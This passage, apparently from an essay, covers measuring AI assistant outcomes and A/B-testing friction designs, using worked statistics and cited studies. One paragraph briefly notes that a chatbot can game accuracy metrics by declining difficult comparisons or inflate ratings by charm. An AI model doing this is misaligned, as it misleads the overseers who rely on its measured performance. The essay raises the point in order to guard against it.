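| Days active | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.11% | 0.64% |
| Sessions | 0.97% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 0.76% |
| Minutes | 0.86% | 0.92% | 0.71% | 0.58% |
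| Messages sent | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.22% |

The associations with days, sessions and minutes were statistically significant, but those with messages were not. All the associations were small. Ten more active days were associated with 0.27 more points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't test whether messages differed significantly from the other counts, so we can't conclude that messages don't matter.

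Message counts were significantly associated with one other answer, how much people felt that they and Ash were working towards shared goals. A company that checked message counts against people's feelings about the chatbot would have concluded that they were a good measure, but it would have had much less reason to think so if it had checked them against how people slept.

The study had no control group, so it can't establish that Ash caused the improvements. People may sign up during a bad month and recover anyway. The study also can't establish that frequent use helps, because improvement may itself lead to more active days. Someone whose sleep is improving may have more energy to keep up a daily habit.

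This is harder to judge because the sample includes only people who completed both surveys. Half of them used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days, compared with 11 days in a random sample of users who were still active in the fourth week. People who left because they felt worse, or well enough to stop, are largely missing. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two disclosed funding or payments from it.

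Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge these limits but suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging longer conversations. Reminders would probably raise the number of active days whether or not they improved anyone's sleep. The company could find out by sending reminders to a random half of new users and asking everyone about their sleep a month later, including those who had stopped using the app.

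### What companies say they optimise for

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the post announcing ChatGPT's break reminders that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI later set a target of increasing daily users by 5%. The target is consistent with the August post, which had already mentioned return visits. But the target had a number and a deadline, and the post didn't explain how OpenAI would measure whether people had done what they came for. When only one of two goals has a number, a team under pressure will probably work towards that one.

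Even a good measure of whether people did what they came for could miss a bad decision. For example, someone who came for a quick recommendation and left with the wrong phone contract would believe they had got what they came for.

Other companies have described different aims, such as engagement for Meta's AI characters. Van Swearingen and colleagues define purpose-built mental-health chatbots as ones whose training rewards health improvement and clinical appropriateness, either alongside or instead of use and satisfaction. Microsoft's search team uses its success rate alongside older measures. Outsiders can't tell from such statements which measure a company would favor if two conflicted. A company would tell them more by committing to publish a case in which it launched a change that helped users but lowered return visits.

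### Slow, narrow and open to gaming

Some outcome metrics are too slow to be practical, but a team can check a sample of phone contracts within days. Teams also don't need to base every launch decision on the slow metrics. The workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments are valuable, because they show whether teams can trust a faster measure for that kind of change.

It is fairer to criticize the measure as narrow. The share of people who pick the cheaper contract doesn't account for reception, irritation or lost time. A team can track time and abandonment as guardrail metrics and ask people what mattered to them. It shouldn't combine everything into one elaborate score, because participants in the same workshop distrusted measures when nobody could explain why they changed. Engagement is also a narrow measure, which is easy to forget because it covers every user.

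Using any measure to decide launches also encourages teams to game it, even if nobody means to cheat. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sent a notification every seven days, the seven-day figure would rise but no longer predict the 60-day one. Teams can game outcome metrics in similar ways. A support team can reduce reopened tickets by hiding the reopen button, and a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining difficult comparisons.

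The team can count everyone who asked for help, including those the chatbot turned away, and it can keep the checked comparisons out of the training data. It can also prefer records that the product can do little to change except by helping the user. For example, the amount on a user's phone bill is a better measure than the user's rating, which a chatbot can raise just by being charming.

For some products, the best outcome to measure may be the user's own considered opinion. Nobody can look up whether an evening with a fictional character was well spent, but a team can ask the user the next day, when they have some distance from it.

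### Outcomes for different products

| Product | Outcome to measure | Earliest reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and contract comparison | Share of people whose choice best fits the needs they stated, in a checked sample | Days | The checker considers only price |
| Customer support | Problem solved without a human or a repeat contact within seven days, plus a check of closed tickets | One week | Customers give up quietly, or notice more mistakes |
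| Coding assistant | Changes that need no reversal or urgent repair within a month | One month | Some bugs stay hidden for longer |
| AI search | Judged success of whole sessions, with the answers checked for accuracy | Days | Careful checking looks like a struggle |
| Home search | How well a property matched the buyer's needs, rated after a tour | Weeks | Disappointed buyers don't reply |
| Professional decision support | Correct decisions on cases with confirmed answers, reported separately for right and wrong AI advice | Days for old cases, months for new ones | The confirmed cases are easier than the rest |
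| Tutoring | Scores on new problems without the AI | Weeks | Students who learned little skip the test |
| Mental-health support | Sleep, relationships and daily activity, compared with a control group | One month or more | People who leave don't answer |
| Entertainment and companionship | Whether people are glad, a day later, that they spent the time | One day | People who enjoyed it are likelier to answer |

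## Running the test and deciding whether to ship

Once a team has chosen an outcome, it can put the question box through an A/B test that measures it. The invented test had 50,000 people per version, but its dashboard left out their decisions. To test the same box properly, the team makes five choices, in this order:

1. It names the outcome and decides how to score it. For the phone contract, it counts the share of people who sign the wrong contract. This is better than counting wrong recommendations accepted, because it includes people whom the box talks out of good advice. (The example keeps the same figures, 10% without the box and 8% with it.)
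2. It picks engagement guardrails and the largest loss it will tolerate on each. Here, the share of people who come back within seven days may fall by up to 2 percentage points, and the share who leave before getting a recommendation may rise by up to 2 points.
3. It randomly assigns users, rather than individual comparisons, to the two versions.
4. It fixes the readout window, for example two whole weeks to enrol people and two more to find out what they signed.
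5. It writes down what it will do for each pattern of results before anyone sees the data.

The written rule can be short. If the number of wrong contracts falls significantly and both guardrails hold, the team ships the box. If the number falls but a guardrail fails, the team changes where or how the box appears and tests it again. If the number doesn't fall, the team drops the box, even if people like it.

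The team should also write down what it expects to get worse. One hypothesis in *To Trust or to Think* was that people would like the more effective designs less. A team that has predicted lower ratings is less likely to abandon a good design when they drop.

### Guardrails that allow for a loss

An ordinary decision rule can reject a design that adds friction even when the loss is within the agreed limit. The Spotify rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe requires that a success metric improves and the guardrails hold, and also that no metric gets significantly worse.

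That last condition would block the launch of the question box. With 50,000 people per version, a fall in return visits from 50% to 49% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The data therefore rule out a fall of 2 points, so the guardrail is met, but they also clearly show a real fall, which the last condition doesn't allow. A team that has agreed to tolerate a loss in a metric has to exempt that metric from the condition. Otherwise, the condition can block a launch over a loss the team has already accepted.

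The usual sample-size calculation can also make the test too small. Schultzberg and colleagues plan each guardrail test on the assumption that the change has no effect on the metric. With about 7,700 people per version, such a change has an 80% chance of passing a guardrail that allows return visits to fall by up to 2 points. If the box really lowers return visits by 1 point, the chance of passing is only about 34%, even though that loss is within the limit. The team should plan for the loss it expects, which takes about 31,000 people per version to keep the 80% chance.

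Adding guardrails also makes it harder for a good change to pass. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. They propose dividing the permitted risk of missing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With two guardrails and a permitted risk of 20%, each test needs power of 1 − 0.2/3, or about 93%.

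A guardrail can trigger human review instead of blocking a change. The system in *AgentX* does this when a metric gets moderately worse, and blocks the change only when the metric gets severely worse. Human review would suit the question box's ratings, since a sharp fall in them may come from very few people.

The team can watch for harm while the test runs, but it shouldn't end the test as soon as the outcome looks good. If a box has no effect and the team checks ten times for a significant difference at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding one. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues check for deterioration ten times, using tests designed for repeated checks, and check for success only once.

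### How many decisions to check

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8% at the 5% significance level, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

independent scored decisions per version. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the team can score only 5% of decisions, it needs about 64,000 decisions per version to get 3,200 scored ones. The 50,000 in the invented test would give 2,500, and about a 70% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the power to 93%, to allow for the two guardrails, takes about 4,900 scored decisions, or 98,000 in total.

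At the earlier price of £5 a check, scoring 3,200 decisions for each of the two versions costs £32,000. That is a lot for one A/B test, but the box was worth nearly £100,000 to the 50,000 people who had it.

The scored decisions should be a random sample. If they come from people who volunteer to report what they signed, the box may change who volunteers. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) makes this point about optional surveys, which can bias a comparison even when assignment to versions is perfectly random.

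These calculations treat every decision as independent, which is reasonable when each person compares contracts once. But if a company puts the same box in an assistant that tells staff how to file their expenses, each employee will use the assistant many times. A careless employee tends to be careless every time, so the team learns less from 20 decisions by one person than from one decision by each of 20 people.

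Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case. If each person makes m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 scored decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the team needs about 9,300 scored decisions per version, from about 465 people. If the correlation were 1, each person's other 19 decisions would add no information, and the team would need 3,200 people per version however many decisions each one made.

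Real users make different numbers of decisions, so Deng and colleagues prefer a more general method. For each person i, the team counts the errors Sᵢ and the scored decisions Nᵢ. The error rate R is the total number of errors divided by the total number of decisions. With K people who make N̄ decisions each on average, the variance of R is approximately

Var(Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ) / (K × N̄²).

Economists usually use the cluster-robust estimator instead, which *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) shows is equivalent to the Delta method. According to *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), ignoring the correlation makes the result look more certain than it is.

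If checking is the main expense, the team can score one random decision from each of 3,200 people instead of 20 from each of 465. This takes about a third as many checks. It also gives everyone equal weight, so the result may differ from the error rate across all decisions if heavy users respond differently to the box.

Randomising individual decisions would avoid most of this extra work, but friction can also affect decisions where it doesn't appear. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four subjects and a button that revealed an AI's answer. Some participants had to click a second time on subjects where they had outscored the AI in a short quiz. They asked for the AI's answer less often on all four subjects, including biology, where nobody had to click twice. If the expense assistant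 showed the box on a random half of each person's decisions, the other half would no longer be a reliable measure of how people behave without it.

### When people leave

A box that doesn't improve decisions can appear to help if hurried people leave when they see it. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 people close the window and choose a contract on their own, and 240 of them pick the wrong one.

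| | Ordinary version | Question box with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left before getting a recommendation | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong contracts among those who left | 0 | 240 |
| Wrong contracts among those who stayed | 1,000 | 760 |
| Error rate among those who stayed | 10% | 8% |
| Error rate among everyone assigned | 10% | 10% |

The improvement the box seems to produce among those who stayed disappears when the team counts everyone it assigned, whether or not they used the box. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

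*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) recommends the same approach for online tests, because users who don't appear are far from a random group. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) explains the result using a test in which an app offers a video to some of its users. The comparison estimates the effect of offering the video, which can differ from the effect of watching it. The effect of offering is the right one to estimate for a launch decision, because shipping the question box also means showing it to people who may refuse to use it.

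Leaving out participants for whom the technology failed can bias a test's results. In the writing experiment by Su and colleagues, 34 of the 94 people in the comparison group never got the text-generating mode before they submitted their essays, 14 of them because a timer stopped working after 20 minutes. The researchers kept all 34 in the analysis, since dropping them would have selectively removed people assigned the longest waits. Of the 445 people who finished the session, they excluded the 47 who failed attention checks. One check came after the writing task, so the version people used could have influenced who failed it.

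Sometimes the team can't find out what happened to the users who left. For click counts, common practice is to record an absent user as zero, as *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains. This doesn't work for error counts, because a zero would mean that everyone who left chose correctly, and the useless box would appear to have an error rate of 7.6%.

The team can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates for the box, which are 7.6% if all 500 chose correctly and 12.6% if all 500 chose wrongly. The ordinary version's 10% lies between them, so the team can't tell from the data whether the box helped.

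A narrower method, called Lee bounds, considers only people who would stay with either version. It assumes that the box never persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. The people who stayed with the box are then all of the right kind, but the ordinary version also kept about 500 people whom the box would have driven away. The team doesn't know which 500, so it tries both extremes:

- If it removes 500 people who chose wrongly, the ordinary version's error rate is 500/9,500, or 5.3%, and the box looks harmful.
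- If it removes 500 people who chose correctly, the rate is 1,000/9,500, or 10.5%, and the box looks helpful.

The result is robust only if the same version does better at both extremes. Before allowing for chance, an apparent fall from 10% to 8% meets this condition only if the box causes no more than about 2.2% of people to leave. This is a good reason to set the guardrail on leaving at 2 points. The team should also try to reach a sample of the people who left, because Lee bounds provide no information about them.

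Uneven dropout is common when one version demands more of people. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people quit during a debunking conversation, compared with three and none in the two control groups. The main analysis reused each dropout's earlier answers, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them, so the researchers added Lee bounds. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback in an online community, shows how much conclusions can depend on this check. The effect of one upvote on whether people posted again held up. For two upvotes, the researchers trimmed 6% of the group with more people remaining, and the bounds included zero for every outcome.

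### Effects that fade or grow

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that launch decisions often rest on short tests, even though the change is meant to last. A design's effect can shrink as people lose interest in something new, called a novelty effect, or grow as they get used to it, which Sadeghi and colleagues call a primacy effect.

In a test on the msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. The gain then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people had expected the old website, clicked again in confusion, and gradually learned what had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more people.

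Users may find the question box less irritating over time. Its benefit may shrink if they stop thinking about the question, or grow if they start checking recommendations by habit.

To look for such changes, the team can compare the gap between versions early and late in the test. Suppose the expense assistant's error rates are 10% without the box and 8% with it in the first week, and 9.9% and 8.9% in the fourth. The gap has halved from 2 percentage points to 1, so a four-week average would overstate the benefit the company can expect later. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend running a test for longer if the effect is still changing.

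The comparison is only fair if the same people are in both weeks. Those who have used a product on many different days are probably its most enthusiastic users, so a trend across days of use can reflect who they are rather than what they have learned. Seasonal changes can also distort the comparison, for example if a rush of unusual claims at the end of the year makes the box more useful. The team would also need about 26,000 independent scored decisions per version in each of the two weeks to reliably detect that the gap has shrunk by 1 point.

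An effect that fades can still be worth having. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test at Pinterest in which a notification badge at first raised the number of daily users by 7%. The gain later fell to 2.5%. Novelty hardly matters for the phone contract because people rarely see the box.

### What an avoided error has to be worth

A statistically significant improvement may still not be worth the time it takes. For every 10,000 decisions, the box prevents 200 errors and takes users 33.3 hours, at 12 seconds per decision. The phone-contract users gain £20,000 from avoiding those errors and lose £500 worth of time, so the box is easily worthwhile.

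The expense assistant is different. If an employee's time costs the company $40 an hour, the 33.3 hours cost $1,333. The box breaks even when an avoided error is worth $1,333/200, or $6.67. Suppose a misfiled expense costs only $5 to correct. The company then loses money by showing the box every time, but it can gain by showing it only on the riskiest 20% of decisions, if this keeps 60% of the benefit:

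| Per 10,000 decisions | Box on every decision | Box on the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 33.3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Cost of the time | $1,333 | $267 |
| Errors avoided | 200 | 120 |
| Value of avoiding them | $1,000 | $600 |
| Net value | −$333 | +$333 |

Targeting works here only because the chosen decisions account for more than their share of the benefit. If the company showed the box on a random 20% of decisions, it would save $200 by avoiding 40 errors but lose $67 overall. Targeting breaks even only if the riskiest 20% account for at least 27% of the benefit.

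On these figures, targeting would be a mistake for the phone contract. It would save users £400 worth of time but leave 80 more people in every 10,000 with the wrong contract, at a cost of £8,000.

The team should also repeat the calculation for the range of effects that its data allow. With 3,200 scored decisions per version, a measured fall of 2 points could reflect a true fall of 0.6 to 3.4 points. The break-even value of avoiding an error is therefore between about $4 and $22, so the company can't be sure the box is justified even when avoiding an error is worth $10. For the phone contract, every effect in the range makes the box worth far more than the time it takes.

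*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes a similar calculation for computer security advice. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up, advice that prevents every such attack is worthwhile only if it takes each user less than about one second a day. Herley also estimated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, their time would cost about 100 times as much as all the losses from that fraud. People who ignored the advice were therefore behaving sensibly. A designer who looks only at the victims will tend to overestimate the value of friction, because they overlook the time it takes from everyone else.

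### When outcomes improve and ratings fall

If people make better decisions but like the product less, the team has five options:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ship to everyone | Errors are expensive and the guardrails hold | Irritation grows after the test |
| Target | Errors are cheap or rare, and the team can predict where they occur | The prediction misses confident mistakes |
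| Make it optional | People differ in what they want and bear their own mistakes | Those who need it most don't use it |
| Redesign | People dislike how the design works more than what it asks of them | The new version loses the benefit |
| Drop | No version is worth the time it takes | The team gives up because of a few bad ratings |

Before choosing, the team should find out why ratings fell. In the invented test, a very small number of annoyed users could account for the fall. If they object to the wording of the question, the team can change it.

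### Choosing where friction appears

The obvious place for the box is where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a design that always shows the AI's prediction but adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. The design measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model gives similar probabilities to several answers. A 60/40 split between two contracts has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, while a 99/1 split has 0.08.

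The design assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, but they aren't always. According to *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, language models rarely express doubt unless prompted, and are strongly overconfident when asked how sure they are. A chatbot that wasn't given the clause on price rises may assign a 99% probability to the wrong contract, so the box wouldn't appear when the user needs it.

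A team can check whether a proposed risk measure predicts the chatbot's mistakes before it builds anything. It ranks the comparisons it has already scored by that measure and counts how many of the mistakes fall in the top fifth. If only 25% do, targeting is little better than chance, which would catch 20%, and the team needs another measure. Whether a contract has a price clause, for example, might predict errors better than the chatbot's own confidence.

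The effect of friction can also depend on the user. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI that sometimes declined to advise made people who felt expert more receptive to its advice and people who didn't less receptive. The paper proposes measuring how expert people feel with a short questionnaire when they start using a product. However, people who accept more advice don't necessarily make better decisions, and people who feel expert can still be wrong.

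Collins and colleagues tested expertise directly, but used only five quiz questions per subject. Someone who knows half the answers has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so the system will treat some weak users as strong. The extra click reduced requests for the AI's answer without significantly changing accuracy, so people relied on the AI somewhat less, but the result doesn't show that they made better decisions. Behaviour also changed on biology, so a team that targets friction has to score decisions with and without the box, or it will miss effects elsewhere.

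### Optional friction

Making the box optional removes most complaints, but it can also remove most of the benefit. Suppose 10% of people turn it on, and they are careful people whose error rate falls from 4% to 3%. The box then prevents 10 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 200. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 9.9%, and the team would need about 1.4 million scored decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

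As with study modes, comparing people who turned the box on with those who didn't would be misleading. Their error rates would be 3% and about 10.7%, but most of that difference would come from who chose to turn it on. A fair test randomly decides who is offered the option, then compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't.

A better compromise is to leave the box on by default and let people in a hurry choose to skip it. People who never open the settings menu then still get the benefit. The team can compare the two defaults in a test and count the errors under each.

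### Redesigning the step

Designs with the same purpose can differ greatly in how annoying they are. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short texts with six kinds of friction and with an ordinary chatbot. All six increased workload, and all took longer on average than writing with no AI. Frustration rose by 2.3 points when people had to draft their own reply first, but by 7.6 when the chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and by 7.5 when its reply disappeared every 15 seconds. One person got around the 20-word rule by typing repeated letters.

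Drafting a reply is the closest of these designs to the question box, so its low frustration is encouraging. However, it was the only one of the six that didn't improve how well people remembered what they had written. The least annoying version may also prompt the least thought, so a team that redesigns its box has to measure the outcome again.

Another option is friction that ends once the user has done the thinking, as in the writing experiment by Su and colleagues. Writers who had to unlock the text-generating mode spent longer writing than those who had an ordinary chatbot from the start, but less time on a later task judging AI-written passages. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups. The writers who had to unlock the mode also sent an average of 7.7 prompts, compared with 3.4 in the other group, so a team that counts messages would have seen this friction as a success.

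It's less clear that the writing requirement itself caused these benefits. The researchers recruited the group with matched waiting times later and separately, so differences between it and the main group may be partly due to who took part. The matched group sent 5.4 prompts, which suggests that restricting the mode for a while accounts for some of the rise.

The team should also compare the box with a version that makes checking easier by showing the price clauses next to the recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the version with the clauses prevents as many errors as the box and takes users less time, the team should ship it instead.

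### Whose time and whose mistake

Users may not want a design even if it improves their decisions. An adult who wants a quick answer about a phone contract may reasonably feel that the chatbot has no right to ask for their reasons. According to the argument from revealed preference, people also know their own circumstances better than the team does.

That argument is strongest when people know what they are risking. Most users of the phone-contract chatbot don't know that one person in ten ends up with the wrong contract. The team can say this next to the box and include a button to skip it. Collins and colleagues did something similar by showing people how often they and the AI tended to be right before asking whether they really wanted the AI's answer. If a user skips the box after reading the warning, the team has good reason to respect that choice, because the user will pay any higher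 bill.

The case for letting people skip a check is weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. A clinician who uses AI to judge whether a psychiatric patient may become violent saves time by skipping the check, but an error can harm the patient or a member of the public. An employer or regulator can fairly require the check, but it still has to work. In a study of such decisions with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

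Friction can also make users work for the company's benefit. Herley notes that banks usually refund customers who lose money to online fraud, so much of the effort customers put into security protects the bank. If customers spend the time and the bank keeps the savings, the friction doesn't benefit customers, even if the savings are worth more than the time. The bank should first look for a check it can do itself.

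The phone contract has the opposite imbalance. Per 10,000 people, users gain £19,500 after subtracting the value of their time, but 100 fewer of them come back. If each lost user costs the company £10, it loses £1,000 and earns nothing directly from the better decisions. So before the test, the team should agree on the tolerated loss with whoever is responsible for revenue.

### Keeping a design that works

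After the box ships, a new manager may try to remove it because it lowers ratings, or a redesign may leave it out. The team should therefore record why it shipped the box, what the box made worse, and which result would justify removing it.

One protection is a comparison group that keeps using the product without the box. *SQR* (2018) advises companies to keep such groups only when they know what they want to learn, because many run for a long time and teach nothing. One reason it gives for keeping a group is a strong belief that people will respond differently over time, which may well apply to friction.

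When the design helps, keeping a comparison group also means that some users go without it. If the chatbot handles 100,000 comparisons a month, a 5% group means about 100 more people a month sign the wrong contract, costing them £10,000 in total. One month provides more than the 3,200 decisions the team needs for a check, so running the group for a month each year is better than keeping it permanently.

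Before removing the box, the team should run another test. *FORTE* (2026) describes a process for removing a different kind of feature, the data inputs of a recommendation model. Engineers retrain the model without the inputs and compare its performance. If performance doesn't change, they run an A/B test for several weeks and proceed only if the online metrics are neutral and the guardrails hold. They then block the inputs in stages.

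The same process would fail to protect the question box if its only metrics were ratings and return visits, because both would improve when the box disappeared. The error rate has to be a guardrail in the removal test. The team could put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the box by allowing removal only if the data rule out a rise in errors of 1 point or more. If removal does not change the error rate, a test with about 9,100 scored decisions per version has an 80% chance of passing.

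Helpful behaviour that comes from the model needs different protection, because a new model can lose it without anyone proposing to remove it. Before each release, the team can run the new model on stored requests that lack essential information and count how often it asks for what is missing. The team can also check the model's recommendations against known answers. A serious decline on either test should block the release even if users prefer the new model, much as OpenAI has promised to block releases for faults such as hallucination.

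These protections shouldn't make the box permanent. Suppose a better model lowers the error rate from 10% to 3% when the box isn't shown, and the box still prevents a fifth of errors. It would then prevent 60 errors per 10,000 decisions, down from 200. In the phone-contract chatbot, preventing those 60 errors is worth £6,000 and takes £500 of people's time, so the box should stay. In the expense assistant, even if the box appeared only on the riskiest 20% of decisions and kept 60% of the benefit, it would prevent 36 errors worth $180 and take $267 of employees' time, so the company should remove it.
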